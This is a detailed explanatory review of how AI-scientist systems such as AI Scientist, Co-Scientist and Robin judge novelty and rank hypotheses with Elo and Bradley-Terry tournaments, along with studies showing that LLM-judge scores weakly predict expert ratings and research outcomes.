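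Several of the ideas were not new. Two of the generated ideas, micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent (splitting the training data into very small groups) and hybrid matrix factorisation, were already known. Two others were seed ideas. One was to adapt the learning rate during training, which the team knew was unoriginal when they included it. The other was e-fold cross-validation, a recently published way to test a model with less computation.

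Beel and colleagues blame the system's reliance on keyword searches. The e-fold case supports this explanation, because the finished manuscript cited none of the existing papers on the method, even though Semantic Scholar lists papers that use exactly the same name. For the other ideas, we can't tell from the labels alone whether the search missed earlier work or the model was too lenient in judging what it found. The model might have found papers on micro-batching and decided that using it to save energy in recommender systems was new enough. The evaluation covers only one research topic, one dataset and one model, and in earlier trials the check occasionally labeled an idea not novel. Still, it shows that strict instructions in the prompt don't guarantee that the model will apply them strictly.

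Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, found the same kind of error on a larger scale. They asked 13 experts to examine 50 machine-written research documents and search for the earlier work behind them. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of these as new proposals, using Si and colleagues' code. The other 14 were examples that developers had already made public, including ten AI Scientist papers. The experts rated the documents on a scale where 5 means that the method corresponds one-to-one to existing work and 4 means that a significant part of it comes from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers whether they agreed.

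Twelve of the 50 documents (24%), including three of the ten AI Scientist papers, kept a score of 4 or 5 after this confirmation. Including cases where the original authors couldn't be reached raises the figure to 36%. The documents that scored 5 had already passed an automated literature check.

Gupta and Pruthi call this plagiarism. The word fits because the documents use other people's methods without credit, but it shouldn't suggest that a model meant to deceive anyone. The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which could have inflated their scores, and in four cases the original authors lowered the score by two points or more. The study also has no comparison group of human-written proposals, so it can't show that machines do this more often than people. The findings are still hard to dismiss because the original authors confirmed a dozen cases.

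### Why a check can be too lax and too strict

Gupta and Pruthi also ran an experiment that separates searching from judging. They had GPT-4o write plagiarised versions of 480 papers and measured how often two language models detected the plagiarism.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
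| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

When given the original paper, Claude recognised the copy 88.8% of the time and GPT-4o 89.0%. When they had to find the paper first, the rates fell to 51.3% and 68.5%. If the models flagged a copy only when they had found the right paper, dividing the second rate by the first implies that the search succeeded in roughly 58% of cases for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. Each proposal copied a single paper, so real ideas that blend several sources are probably harder to trace. The experiment can't measure false alarms, because every proposal was a copy and a check that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

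The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, because the same software can make both kinds of error. A check can miss known work, however strict its judge is, if the search doesn't return the earlier paper, and a strict judge can reject new work if the search returns papers that are merely related. Beel and colleagues saw the first problem when they left the system to do its own search. Liu and colleagues, who made the original paper easy to find, mostly saw the second.

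The judge model and the setting also matter. Gupta and Pruthi report that Si and colleagues' original filter, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a search of Semantic Scholar, removes only about 1% of proposals. In the audit, which used Sonnet 4.6 and a pool of closely related papers, the filter rejected 96% of the later-realised ideas. Both the model and the pool changed, so it isn't clear which had the larger effect, but a developer who had tested the filter in only one setting could not have predicted how it behaves in the other.

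Language models do not always judge novelty strictly. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tested several models by giving them a research idea, the related papers and a five-level scale with written definitions. The models mostly chose 3 or 4 and avoided rating an idea "not novel", even when that was the correct rating. A model that rates this way looks lenient if the pass mark is 3 but harsh if it is 4, the mark the auditors used for ResearchAgent.

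Small changes of wording can have a similar effect. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, gave models pairs of ideas and asked which one was novel. One version of the prompt said that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When the team deleted that sentence, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, whichever idea was novel.

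The same team compared an AI Scientist search agent with plain prompts that ask a model whether an idea is novel. The cheapest plain prompt did better than the agent in every setup. The team also examined ten cases where adding papers had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and found errors in both directions. In one case, the judge first accepted an idea that combined two concepts as novel, then dismissed it as a combination of existing parts after seeing a separate paper on each concept. In another, it first identified an idea as a mixture of known components, but called it novel after the search returned no paper with the same mixture.

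Sternlicht and colleagues set a higher standard for novelty than Liu and colleagues, which makes the two groups' accuracy figures harder to compare. Sternlicht and colleagues ask whether an idea is original enough for a top conference, and a computer science professor who examined 30 of their machine-written ideas judged none of them novel. Liu and colleagues ask only whether an earlier paper has already done the work, so an obvious combination that nobody has published would meet their standard but not Sternlicht and colleagues'. The AI Scientist's prompt includes both standards, so some of its false alarms may be judgements that an idea is too small rather than mistakes about whether it has been done before.

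## How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses by tournament

Even a perfect novelty check would leave a long, unranked list of unpublished ideas. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) treats choosing among plausible hypotheses as a harder problem than generating them. To choose, Co-Scientist has a language model compare hypotheses two at a time and converts the results into ratings like those used in chess.

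### From proposal to first match

Suppose a scientist asks for new drug targets against liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. The generation agent reads relevant papers and drafts the hypothesis that a certain enzyme, which changes how tightly cells pack their DNA, keeps scar-forming cells active, so a drug that blocks the enzyme should reduce scarring. This example is made up, but it resembles a Co-Scientist proposal that researchers later tested in the laboratory.

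The reflection agent then does a quick first review of the hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, along with a preliminary safety check. This review doesn't use web search, so it relies only on the model's training. It can reject an obvious mistake with little compute, but it can't account for a paper published last month.

If the hypothesis survives, the agent gives it a full review using web search. It examines the hypothesis's reasoning and assumptions, lists the parts that earlier papers already cover, and judges the rest. In the enzyme example, the agent might find papers that link the enzyme to scarring in the kidney but none in the liver.

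The agent can also do what Gottweis and colleagues call deep verification. It splits the hypothesis into assumptions, splits those further, and checks each one separately from the argument it supports. The enzyme hypothesis assumes that the scar-forming cells contain the enzyme, that the enzyme affects the relevant genes, and that a drug can block it without killing healthy cells. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the agent considers whether the hypothesis depends on it or whether a later revision could fix the hypothesis.

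In a "simulation review", the agent goes through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step. The simulation is a model's written description of what it expects to happen. According to Google DeepMind, the system spends most of its computation verifying hypotheses and can consult specialised databases such as ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) and UniProt (proteins).

The hypothesis enters the tournament with a rating of 1200, as every new hypothesis does. A pool of 100 hypotheses contains 4,950 possible pairs, too many to compare, so the ranking agent has to choose which to match. It favours pairs that are close together on the proximity agent's map of similar hypotheses, and it prioritises hypotheses that are new or ranked near the top. The enzyme idea would probably meet another idea about DNA packing before one about gut bacteria. Similar ideas are easier to compare, but a mediocre hypothesis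 may win matches because the similar ideas it faces are worse.

### What the judge compares

For lower-ranked hypotheses, the ranking agent makes a single comparison. The model receives the research goal, the evaluation criteria, both hypotheses and a review of each, and it ends its answer by naming the better hypothesis. It has instructions to ignore any numerical scores in the reviews, because scores from separate reviews may not be comparable. This precaution is sensible, given that the AI Scientist's scores for its own ideas cluster at 8 and 9.

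Matches between top-ranked hypotheses are debates. A model writes a discussion among imaginary experts, usually in three to five turns and at most ten. The experts summarise both hypotheses, raise questions and weaknesses, and then must choose one to go ahead. Gottweis and colleagues use this longer format partly to reduce ordering bias, a model's tendency to favour a hypothesis because of its position in the prompt.

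The criteria differ somewhat from step to step:

| Step | What the model judges |
|---|---|
| First review | Correctness, quality, novelty and a preliminary view of safety, without web search |
| Full review | Correctness, quality and novelty, with web search |
| Single comparison | The criteria in the research plan |
| Debate | The criteria in the research plan, plus likely correctness, practical use, level of detail, novelty and whether the idea is desirable to carry out |

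Co-Scientist derives a research plan from the scientist's goal, including the scientist's preferences for judging hypotheses. In an example from Gottweis and colleagues about the nerve disease ALS, the scientist asks for a new hypothesis about the cause, a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment, and the resulting plan lists novelty and feasibility as the attributes to judge. The comparison prompts have a slot for these preferences, so a sentence in the goal can affect every match.

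The preferences have no numerical weights. If one hypothesis is more novel and the other more feasible, the model decides which matters more, and it may decide differently in the next match. A scientist who wants a particular trade-off has to state it, for example by writing that the experiment must fit into six months and that novelty is less important.

After the system starts, scientists can also refine the goal, write their own reviews, or enter their own hypotheses, which compete with Co-Scientist's in the same tournament.

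### Evolution and feedback

If the enzyme hypothesis does well, the evolution agent generates new hypotheses from it. The agent can search the literature to fill a gap in the argument, simplify the idea, make it more practical, combine it with another leading hypothesis, or deliberately move away from it. For example, a new hypothesis might keep the enzyme but propose blocking it with an approved cancer drug.

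The descendant enters the pool alongside its parent and has to win its own matches, so a bad revision can't destroy a good idea. This is a strength of the design, because a revision can easily make a proposal smoother while removing what made it interesting.

The meta-review agent summarises recurring problems in the reviews and debates, along with the patterns behind wins and losses. The software adds this summary to the other agents' prompts, without changing the underlying model. For instance, if reviewers keep objecting that proposals contain no test for toxicity, later proposals will probably include one.

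Google DeepMind says the tournament draws on principles from AlphaGo and AlphaStar, its systems for the board game Go and the video game StarCraft II, which improved by playing against versions of themselves. The biggest difference is that a language model picks the winners in Co-Scientist, whereas the rules of the game determine who wins in Go. The feedback then helps other agents produce hypotheses that such a model rates highly. Those hypotheses may be better science, or they may just do more to address the objections the model tends to raise.

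*Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a paper on a different approach to automated discovery, similarly describes Co-Scientist as optimising against an internal score from a language model. The system doesn't calculate how probable each mechanism is given the data, and laboratory tests happen outside it. The ranking can still be useful, since human scientists also have to choose many projects by argument before they have data.

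### How Elo ratings work

The physicist Arpad Elo developed the rating system for chess. If hypothesis A has rating Ra and hypothesis B has rating Rb, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

With no draws, E is the predicted probability that A wins. If A is rated 1400 and B is rated 1200, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Since 10 to the power of −0.5 is about 0.32, E is about 1/1.32, or 76%. E depends only on the difference between the ratings, so it would be the same for hypotheses rated 2400 and 2200.

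After the match, the rating changes according to how surprising the result was:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − E)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K, the update factor, sets how far a single match can move a rating. The examples here use 32, a traditional value in chess, for illustration. The hypothesis rated 1400 gains 32 × 0.24, or about 8 points, if it beats the one rated 1200, and drops 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, if it loses. Its opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

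A new hypothesis rated 1200 gains 16 points for beating another rated 1200. The gains shrink as its rating rises, and with this value of K it would need 18 straight wins against opponents rated 1200 to pass 1400. A good hypothesis that arrives late in a run may therefore have a modest rating because it has played few matches, which is a good reason to give new hypotheses priority for matches.

The 76% is the predicted chance that the language model acting as judge will prefer the first hypothesis. It does not directly indicate whether that hypothesis is true. If the judge is consistently biased toward detailed proposals, those proposals will get high ratings, and the formula will still predict the judge's verdicts very well.

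Ratings are also relative to the other hypotheses in the same run. The winner of each match gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average stays at 1200 whether the hypotheses are good or bad. If all 100 hypotheses in a run are wrong, some will still win most of their matches and finish far above the rest. A hypothesis rated 1400 in one run therefore isn't necessarily better than one rated 1300 in another.

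### Whether higher-rated answers are better

Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings on a particularly hard subset of GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Co-Scientist generated and rated answers to each question, and the team grouped the answers by rating and calculated the share correct in each group. Accuracy generally rose with the rating, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

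This is the only one of the team's evaluations of the ratings that has an answer key, and it is good evidence that the judge's choices aren't random or based on style alone. But the 78.4% depends on the generator as well as the judge. If nine out of ten generated answers to a question are correct, a random pick will usually be correct too. The ranking's contribution is the difference in accuracy between the top-rated answer and a random one from the same pool.

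The bigger problem is that exam questions have known answers. A model may pick the right answer because it fits the training data, whereas a correct hypothesis about an unsolved question may contradict most papers. GPQA also doesn't measure novelty, which is one of the main things the tournament should select for. The test shows that the judge can often identify correct answers in established science, which is probably necessary but not sufficient for judging new science.

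The team also looked at 203 research goals people had entered into the system. They divided each run into ten equal periods and tracked the highest rating and the average of the ten highest ratings. Both rose over time, which they present as evidence that more computation leads to better hypotheses.

The rise is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. Even when the average rating is fixed, the top ratings can climb as the system adds hypotheses and plays more matches. If coin tosses decided a long tournament among 100 equally good hypotheses, a rough calculation with K at 32 puts the luckiest about 130 points above the starting rating. The curves may well reflect real improvement, since later hypotheses have to beat earlier ones to reach the top. But Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings come from the system's own evaluation, not an independent ground truth.

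In a smaller comparison, seven biomedical experts supplied 15 difficult research goals and their best guess at a solution to each. The team rated these guesses on the same scale as Co-Scientist's hypotheses and answers from several other language models. With enough computing time, Co-Scientist's best hypotheses received the highest ratings.

That partly answers the objection about relative ratings, because the pool now includes guesses that Co-Scientist didn't write. But the experts only provided the goals and the guesses, and the automatic ratings still determined the winners. Co-Scientist had also repeatedly revised its hypotheses in response to the same kind of criticism, while the experts' guesses hadn't been revised this way. An expert's short guess could easily lose to a long, well-defended proposal even if the guess was right.

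For 11 of the goals, experts rated the outputs of Co-Scientist and several other models for novelty and impact, and ranked them by overall preference. Co-Scientist did best, with average scores of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, and an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is the best. For a typical goal, then, the experts ranked one or two rival outputs above Co-Scientist's. With only 11 goals, this is a modest lead at most.

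The experts' scores also measure how promising an idea looks, which is all anyone can judge before the experiment. The experts compared different systems, so their judgments don't test the tournament itself. A direct test would give them the highest- and lowest-rated hypotheses from the same run, with the ratings hidden, to see whether they preferred the same ones as the judge.

### What happened in the laboratory

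People chose which hypotheses to test in the laboratory. The leukaemia specialists, for example, picked five drugs from a list of thirty. For liver fibrosis, Co-Scientist proposed three epigenetic targets, proteins that influence which genes a cell uses without altering the genes. Researchers at Stanford University tested drugs against these targets on organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells.

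Another follow-up tested whether Co-Scientist could reproduce an unpublished discovery. Researchers at Imperial College London had found that a family of mobile DNA elements spreads between species of bacteria by using tails from different viruses that infect bacteria. The team asked Co-Scientist how the elements spread and gave it some background material, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched the discovery.

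This case comes closest to testing the ranking on a real research question, because an unpublished answer existed and the system ranked it first. But it is only one question, and the researchers' earlier publications may have narrowed the possibilities. The drug studies are harder to interpret because, without a matching set of low-ranked candidates in the same experiments, nobody can tell whether highly ranked candidates were more likely to succeed. Few laboratories would want to pay for such a comparison, since half the budget would go to testing candidates that looked unpromising.

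### Robin's version of the tournament

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that also ranks by pairwise comparison but calculates the result differently. Given the name of a disease, Robin proposes ten possible mechanisms, each with a laboratory test for studying it. A language model compares these proposals in pairs, and the winning proposal determines the experiment. Robin then proposes thirty drugs for that experiment and ranks them in a second tournament by scientific rationale, pharmacological profile and the methods of the supporting studies.

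Robin compares every possible pair when there are 25 or fewer candidates, which is at most 300 pairs. If there are more, it draws 300 pairs at random. With 30 drugs there are 435 possible pairs, so the judge compares about two-thirds of them, and each drug has 20 matches on average.

Robin converts the wins into strengths with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Each candidate has a positive strength p, and the probability that candidate i beats candidate j is

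P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The software estimates the strengths that best fit all the results together. If there are only two drugs and one wins three matches out of four, its estimated strength is three times the other's. Replacing p with 10^(R/400) turns this formula into the Elo formula, so a threefold difference in strength corresponds to about 190 Elo points.

Elo updates the ratings after each match, so the order of the matches affects them. If two hypotheses start level and each beats the other once, the winner of the second match finishes about 3 points ahead with K at 32, whereas Bradley-Terry would rate them equal. Elo suits Co-Scientist because new hypotheses keep arriving during the run. Robin has a fixed list, so it can wait for all the results and use Bradley-Terry. If the judge picks winners for the wrong qualities, neither method corrects the error.

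Robin's developers did more than Co-Scientist's to align the judge with human preferences. Experts first compared some of Robin's drug proposals in pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned their choices into a prompt for the judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's o4-mini generates the hypotheses, so the generator and judge come from different model families, unlike in Co-Scientist.

On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten. Random selection from a list of thirty would produce an overlap of 3.3. The result is good, but the prompt was written to produce agreement with experts, and the experts can be wrong about which drugs work.

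Ghareeb and colleagues also repeated identical comparisons. The judge chose the same hypothesis 88% of the time and the human experts 61%, while random choice would give 50%. The experts' low figure suggests that many of their choices were close to arbitrary, which limits what agreement with them can show. The judge's consistency helps produce a stable ranking but doesn't show that the ranking is accurate, since a judge that always picked the longer proposal would be even more consistent.

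For dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, the researchers tested the top five entries in the ranking. They used the results to start another round, testing ten more drugs, and found that ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, increased retinal cells' ability to clear away debris the most. Robin's own data analysis found a 7.5-fold increase, while a human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Such a large gap is a reason for caution about the 7.5-fold figure. Nature Asia notes that any such treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

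Unlike Co-Scientist's tournament, Robin's workflow includes a step where laboratory data can correct the model's predictions. If a drug wins every comparison but has no effect on the cells, that result is used in the next round.

### The leaderboard in Google's tool

People who use Co-Scientist through Hypothesis Generation see the tournament results as a leaderboard. Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation* describes an "Ideas" tab that lists the generated proposals by Elo rating and groups them as "High Potential" or "Non-Viable".

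Elo ratings alone can't justify those labels, because a rating shows only how a proposal did against others. Calling a proposal non-viable requires another standard, such as whether a review found a serious flaw. If the tool used only a rating cutoff, a run with only weak ideas would still produce some "High Potential" ones. Google's guide doesn't explain how the tool assigns the labels, so users are better off reading the reasoning behind a proposal than relying on its label.

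Before the run, the user answers questions about the research challenge, the areas to explore and any preferences, including constraints on the solution. The user can check the final specification and then choose a Standard Run or a more thorough Advanced Run. A run may take several hours. A user who tries both types on the same goal can compare the proposals but not their ratings, because the ratings from each run come from a separate pool.

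Google also suggests wording for scientists who publish work based on the tool to disclose that they used it to generate and prioritise hypotheses, and on what date. The wording doesn't include the tested hypothesis's rating or leaderboard position. If scientists reported both numbers with their results, including failures, other researchers could eventually check whether higher-ranked hypotheses succeed more often.

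## Whether the scores predict good research

A ranking of ideas is useful only if the top-ranked ideas lead to better research than the rest. Testing this means carrying out low-ranked ideas as well as high-ranked ones. That is relatively cheap in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with text, because many projects need only a computer and access to a language model. A group at Stanford University ran such a test in NLP by having experts rate written ideas and then having other experts carry some of them out.

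### What experts thought of the ideas

For the first stage, Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 104 NLP researchers (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024). Of these, 49 wrote one idea each, 79 reviewed ideas, and 24 did both. The ideas all concerned new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as bias, coding and mathematics. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed near-duplicates, and ranked the remaining 200 or so by comparing them in pairs.

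The reviewers compared three groups of 49 ideas: the researchers' ideas, the agent's top-ranked ideas, and ideas the study's first author picked by hand from the agent's output. They didn't know which group an idea came from. To hide stylistic clues, the team gave every writer the same template and had a language model rewrite all the ideas in one style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling human ideas from machine ideas, with 50% accuracy.

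On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the agent's top-ranked ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant in three tests. Human ideas scored slightly higher on feasibility (6.61 against 6.34), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the researchers. Most of them (37 of 49) thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas, while the agent submitted the best of thousands. The reviewers also gave little weight to whether an idea would work. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

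### What happened when people carried them out

In the second stage, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, randomly assigned ideas from the first study to researchers, 43 of whom completed a project, 24 with machine-written ideas and 19 with human ones. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

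| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the machine ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The machine ideas scored higher at first and lower at the end, although the final differences aren't statistically significant when each project counts once. The study therefore gives good evidence that reviewers had overrated the machine ideas, but only weak evidence that those ideas were worse than the human ones.

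For an AI scientist system, the more important result is that the ideas that scored highest on paper mostly didn't do best in practice. Overall scores before and after execution correlated at −0.09 for machine ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. Excitement scores for machine ideas correlated at −0.32. In groups this small, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the study can't rule out a weak relationship in either direction. But if expert scores strongly predicted results, the study would probably have detected it.

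The researchers made about three changes per project, mostly to datasets, models and other experimental details. One machine idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Six others included human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. The plan to recruit native speakers was a major reason reviewers had been excited about one of these six. Even without those six projects, scores for the machine ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ones.

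Si and colleagues put more weight on the information available to reviewers. Reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would work, but once the project was finished, they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative or needed too much computation.

The study's main weakness is its narrow scope. It covered 43 projects, all about prompting, and its AI ideas came from a 2024 model. The researchers also spent more time on the human ideas, an average of 113 hours against 94 for the AI ideas. This may explain part of the gap, though reviewers rated code quality the same in both groups.

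### Judging ideas and judging papers

Defenders of LLM judges often argue that human reviewers disagree too. In 2021, the NeurIPS conference organisers had two committees independently review the same papers. Si and colleagues put the committees' consistency at 66.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. In its developers' tests, the AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 70% to 72% on finished papers. The two figures come from different sets of papers, but they suggest the Automated Reviewer predicts a conference's decisions about as well as a second human committee would.

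However, this doesn't carry over to ideas. Si and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could distinguish the ideas that experts rated in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. They also split the human reviewers in half and measured how well one half's ratings predicted the other's.

| Who judged | What they judged | Accuracy or agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 reviewers | Finished papers on language models | 71.9% |
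| Automated Reviewer | Finished papers | 70–72% |
| NeurIPS 2021 committees | Finished papers | 66.0% |
| Expert reviewers | Ideas | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing pairs | Ideas | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o, scoring one at a time | Ideas | 50.0% |
| Automated Reviewer | Ideas | 43.3% |

The Automated Reviewer did worse than guessing on ideas, but this may be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 60 ideas. If the set was that small, none of the LLM judges did reliably better or worse than guessing. The human experts weren't much better, even though they had a form that defined the scores.

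Finished papers are easier to judge than proposals because they contain results. A reviewer can check whether the method outperformed the alternatives and whether the experiment was sound, while someone reading a proposal has to guess. The developers designed the Automated Reviewer for papers, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well a similar model can choose which ideas to test.

Papers with their results removed are still not a good test of how well a model judges ideas. When Si and colleagues rewrote conference papers as proposals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one from a pair 71.4% of the time, so they chose it to rank their agent's ideas. Its accuracy on the study's own ideas was only 53.3%. A proposal based on a finished paper describes a method that already works, and the model may have seen some of the papers in training.

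The defence also doesn't account for how human and LLM errors can differ. Disagreement among people is partly random, so adding reviewers makes the average more reliable. An LLM judge can make the same mistake every time, and repeating the question won't remove it. Even a judge that matched the experts perfectly would be a poor predictor, because the experts' own scores hardly predicted which ideas would turn out well.

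### When experts and LLM judges disagree

Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) studied research questions, which are simpler to judge than full ideas because they don't include a method. The team used language models to reconstruct 1,434 questions from 746 computer science papers. For each question, other models generated five new ones from the earlier work behind it.

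In 50 cases, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of five questions from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without knowing which was which, and judged which was less obvious. Two LLM judges used the same criteria.

| Judge | Authors' question less obvious | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 39 | 7 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 28 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 41 | 5 |
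| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 26 | 15 |

The side-by-side scoring exaggerates the contrast. An LLM judge rates all six questions together, and GPT-5.5 wins if any of its five questions beats the authors' single question. If a judge ranked six equally good questions at random, without ties, GPT-5.5 would win five times out of six, or 83% of the time. With Gemini as the judge, it won 41 times out of 50, or 82%. Gemini's verdicts may therefore reflect the number of attempts more than a preference for machine-written questions.

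That doesn't explain why the experts mostly preferred the authors' questions. They said that many of the generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. The authors' questions had an advantage, because they came from well-cited papers and were reconstructed by a model that could see the finished work. There were only two experts, and they agreed with each other in 60% of cases, so the result is a reason to be cautious about LLM judges but doesn't reliably measure how wrong they are.

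### Comparing ratings with later papers

Another approach avoids both kinds of judge and checks whether researchers later published something similar. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had Meta's Llama 3.3 generate 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them, the model read papers from before June 2023, and for the other half it received only the name of the topic. Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. Each sufficiently similar paper has an impact score:

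impact = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

Here citations are scaled to between 0 and 1, and venue is 1 for a top conference and 0 otherwise. An idea receives the highest impact score among its matches, or zero if it has no matches.

The ideas based on earlier papers had an average HindSight score of 0.297, and the others averaged 0.119. An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the two groups almost equally for overall quality (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10) and rated the first group as less novel. Within that group, judged novelty had a correlation of −0.29 with the HindSight score, so the ideas the judge rated as more novel were less likely to resemble influential later work. The correlation in the other group was −0.14, which could be due to chance.

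Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that Qwen3, a 2025 model, may have been trained on many of the later papers. It would then rate an idea that matches a published paper as less novel, which would be correct by 2025 standards. A judge trained only on text from before June 2023 would provide a cleaner test.

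The generator has a similar problem because its training data runs to December 2023, six months past the cutoff. Some of its apparent predictions may therefore come from research it was trained on. The overlap affects both groups, so it doesn't by itself explain the gap between them, but it weakens the claim that the ideas anticipated later research.

Jiang acknowledges that the score also favors conventional ideas. An idea that nobody pursued gets zero, whether it was bad or too unusual for anyone to try.

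### Both AI Scientist versions on one benchmark

These studies provide little evidence about the AI Scientist's own ideas. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared both versions of the AI Scientist with other methods on LiveIdeaBench, a benchmark in which a system receives a scientific keyword and LLM judges rate its ideas. They used 40 of the benchmark's 1,180 keywords and ran only the idea-generation step of each version. Three LLM judges scored originality and feasibility. To score methodological novelty, the judges also read up to ten related papers and estimated how much of the proposed method had already been used for the same task.

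These are the averages with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, on scales with a maximum of 10:

| Method | Originality | Feasibility | Methodological novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 6.38 | 4.38 | 5.36 |
| AI Scientist, template-based | 4.69 | 7.90 | 5.81 |
| AI Scientist, template-free | 6.13 | 6.02 | 6.23 |
| Si and colleagues' agent | 7.16 | 4.37 | 6.88 |
| CAR, the team's own system | 6.75 | 4.97 | 6.63 |

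The template-based version produced the most feasible and least original ideas, and Si and colleagues' agent did roughly the opposite. The template-free version fell in between. Which system is best depends on how much feasibility one would give up for originality, which the benchmark can't determine. Switching the underlying model from GPT-5.4 to GLM-5.2 raised the template-based version's originality to 5.66 and lowered its feasibility to 6.29.

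The plain prompt's ranking depended heavily on the measure. It beat both AI Scientist versions on originality with GPT-5.4 but came last on methodological novelty, for which the judges had related papers to read.

The main weakness is again the judges. Yu and colleagues compared the judges' scores with the expert ratings from the 2024 Stanford study and found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. These correlations are positive but leave most of the variation in expert opinion unexplained. The team had used those ratings while developing the methodological novelty judge, so its correlation of 0.39 may be too high.

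Besides collecting ratings, the team had one agent carry out ideas from different methods on machine-learning and biomedical tasks. CAR won more of the pairwise comparisons than any other AI method. This is better evidence than a judge's opinion because it measures results, though improving a benchmark score is only one kind of good research.

### Why the measures disagree

Novelty depends on past work, feasibility on the available resources, and value on what the research leads to. An idea that does well on one won't necessarily do well on the others, so a low correlation doesn't always mean that a judge made a mistake.

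*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) discusses MLRC-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research competitions. Ratings of a method's novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with its performance. The ratings may still have been accurate, because a method can be both new and useless. But selecting methods for their rated novelty would not have improved performance.

Some benchmarks make matters worse by scoring something other than what they claim to measure. AI Idea Bench, which is built on 3,495 published papers, splits an idea into steps, finds papers related to each step and infers feasibility from those papers' citations. Zhang and colleagues point out that citations don't show that a method suits its step, or that the steps work together. For example, a plan to train a very large neural network on the records of fifty patients could get a high feasibility score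 because papers on large networks have thousands of citations, even though fifty patients are far too few.

Measures based on similar wording have a related problem, since a question can be far from a paper in wording and still be a small adjustment of it. Sinhahajari and colleagues compared questions with the background papers using software that measures similarity of meaning. The authors' questions were closer to those papers than the generated ones were, even though the experts had called the generated questions narrow.

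Even a single measure can produce different results. Sternlicht and colleagues had LLM judges compare the novelty of ideas from a stronger and a weaker model. Changing only the judge's prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. It also moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points, a shift large enough that a developer could easily mistake it for progress.

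### Optimising for a similar model's score

AI scientist systems use scores to select ideas, which makes scoring errors matter more. An idea can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrated it, and generating more ideas gives a system more chances to find either kind.

As a rough calculation, suppose the judge's scores and expert ratings both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.38 as in the LiveIdeaBench study. If a system picks the idea with the highest judge's score out of 100, that idea's score will typically be 2.5 standard deviations above average (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). Its expected expert rating will be only about 0.95 standard deviations above average (0.38 × 2.5). In the 2025 study, expert scores had almost no correlation with results after execution. With a correlation that low, picking the highest-scoring idea would barely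 improve the expected results.

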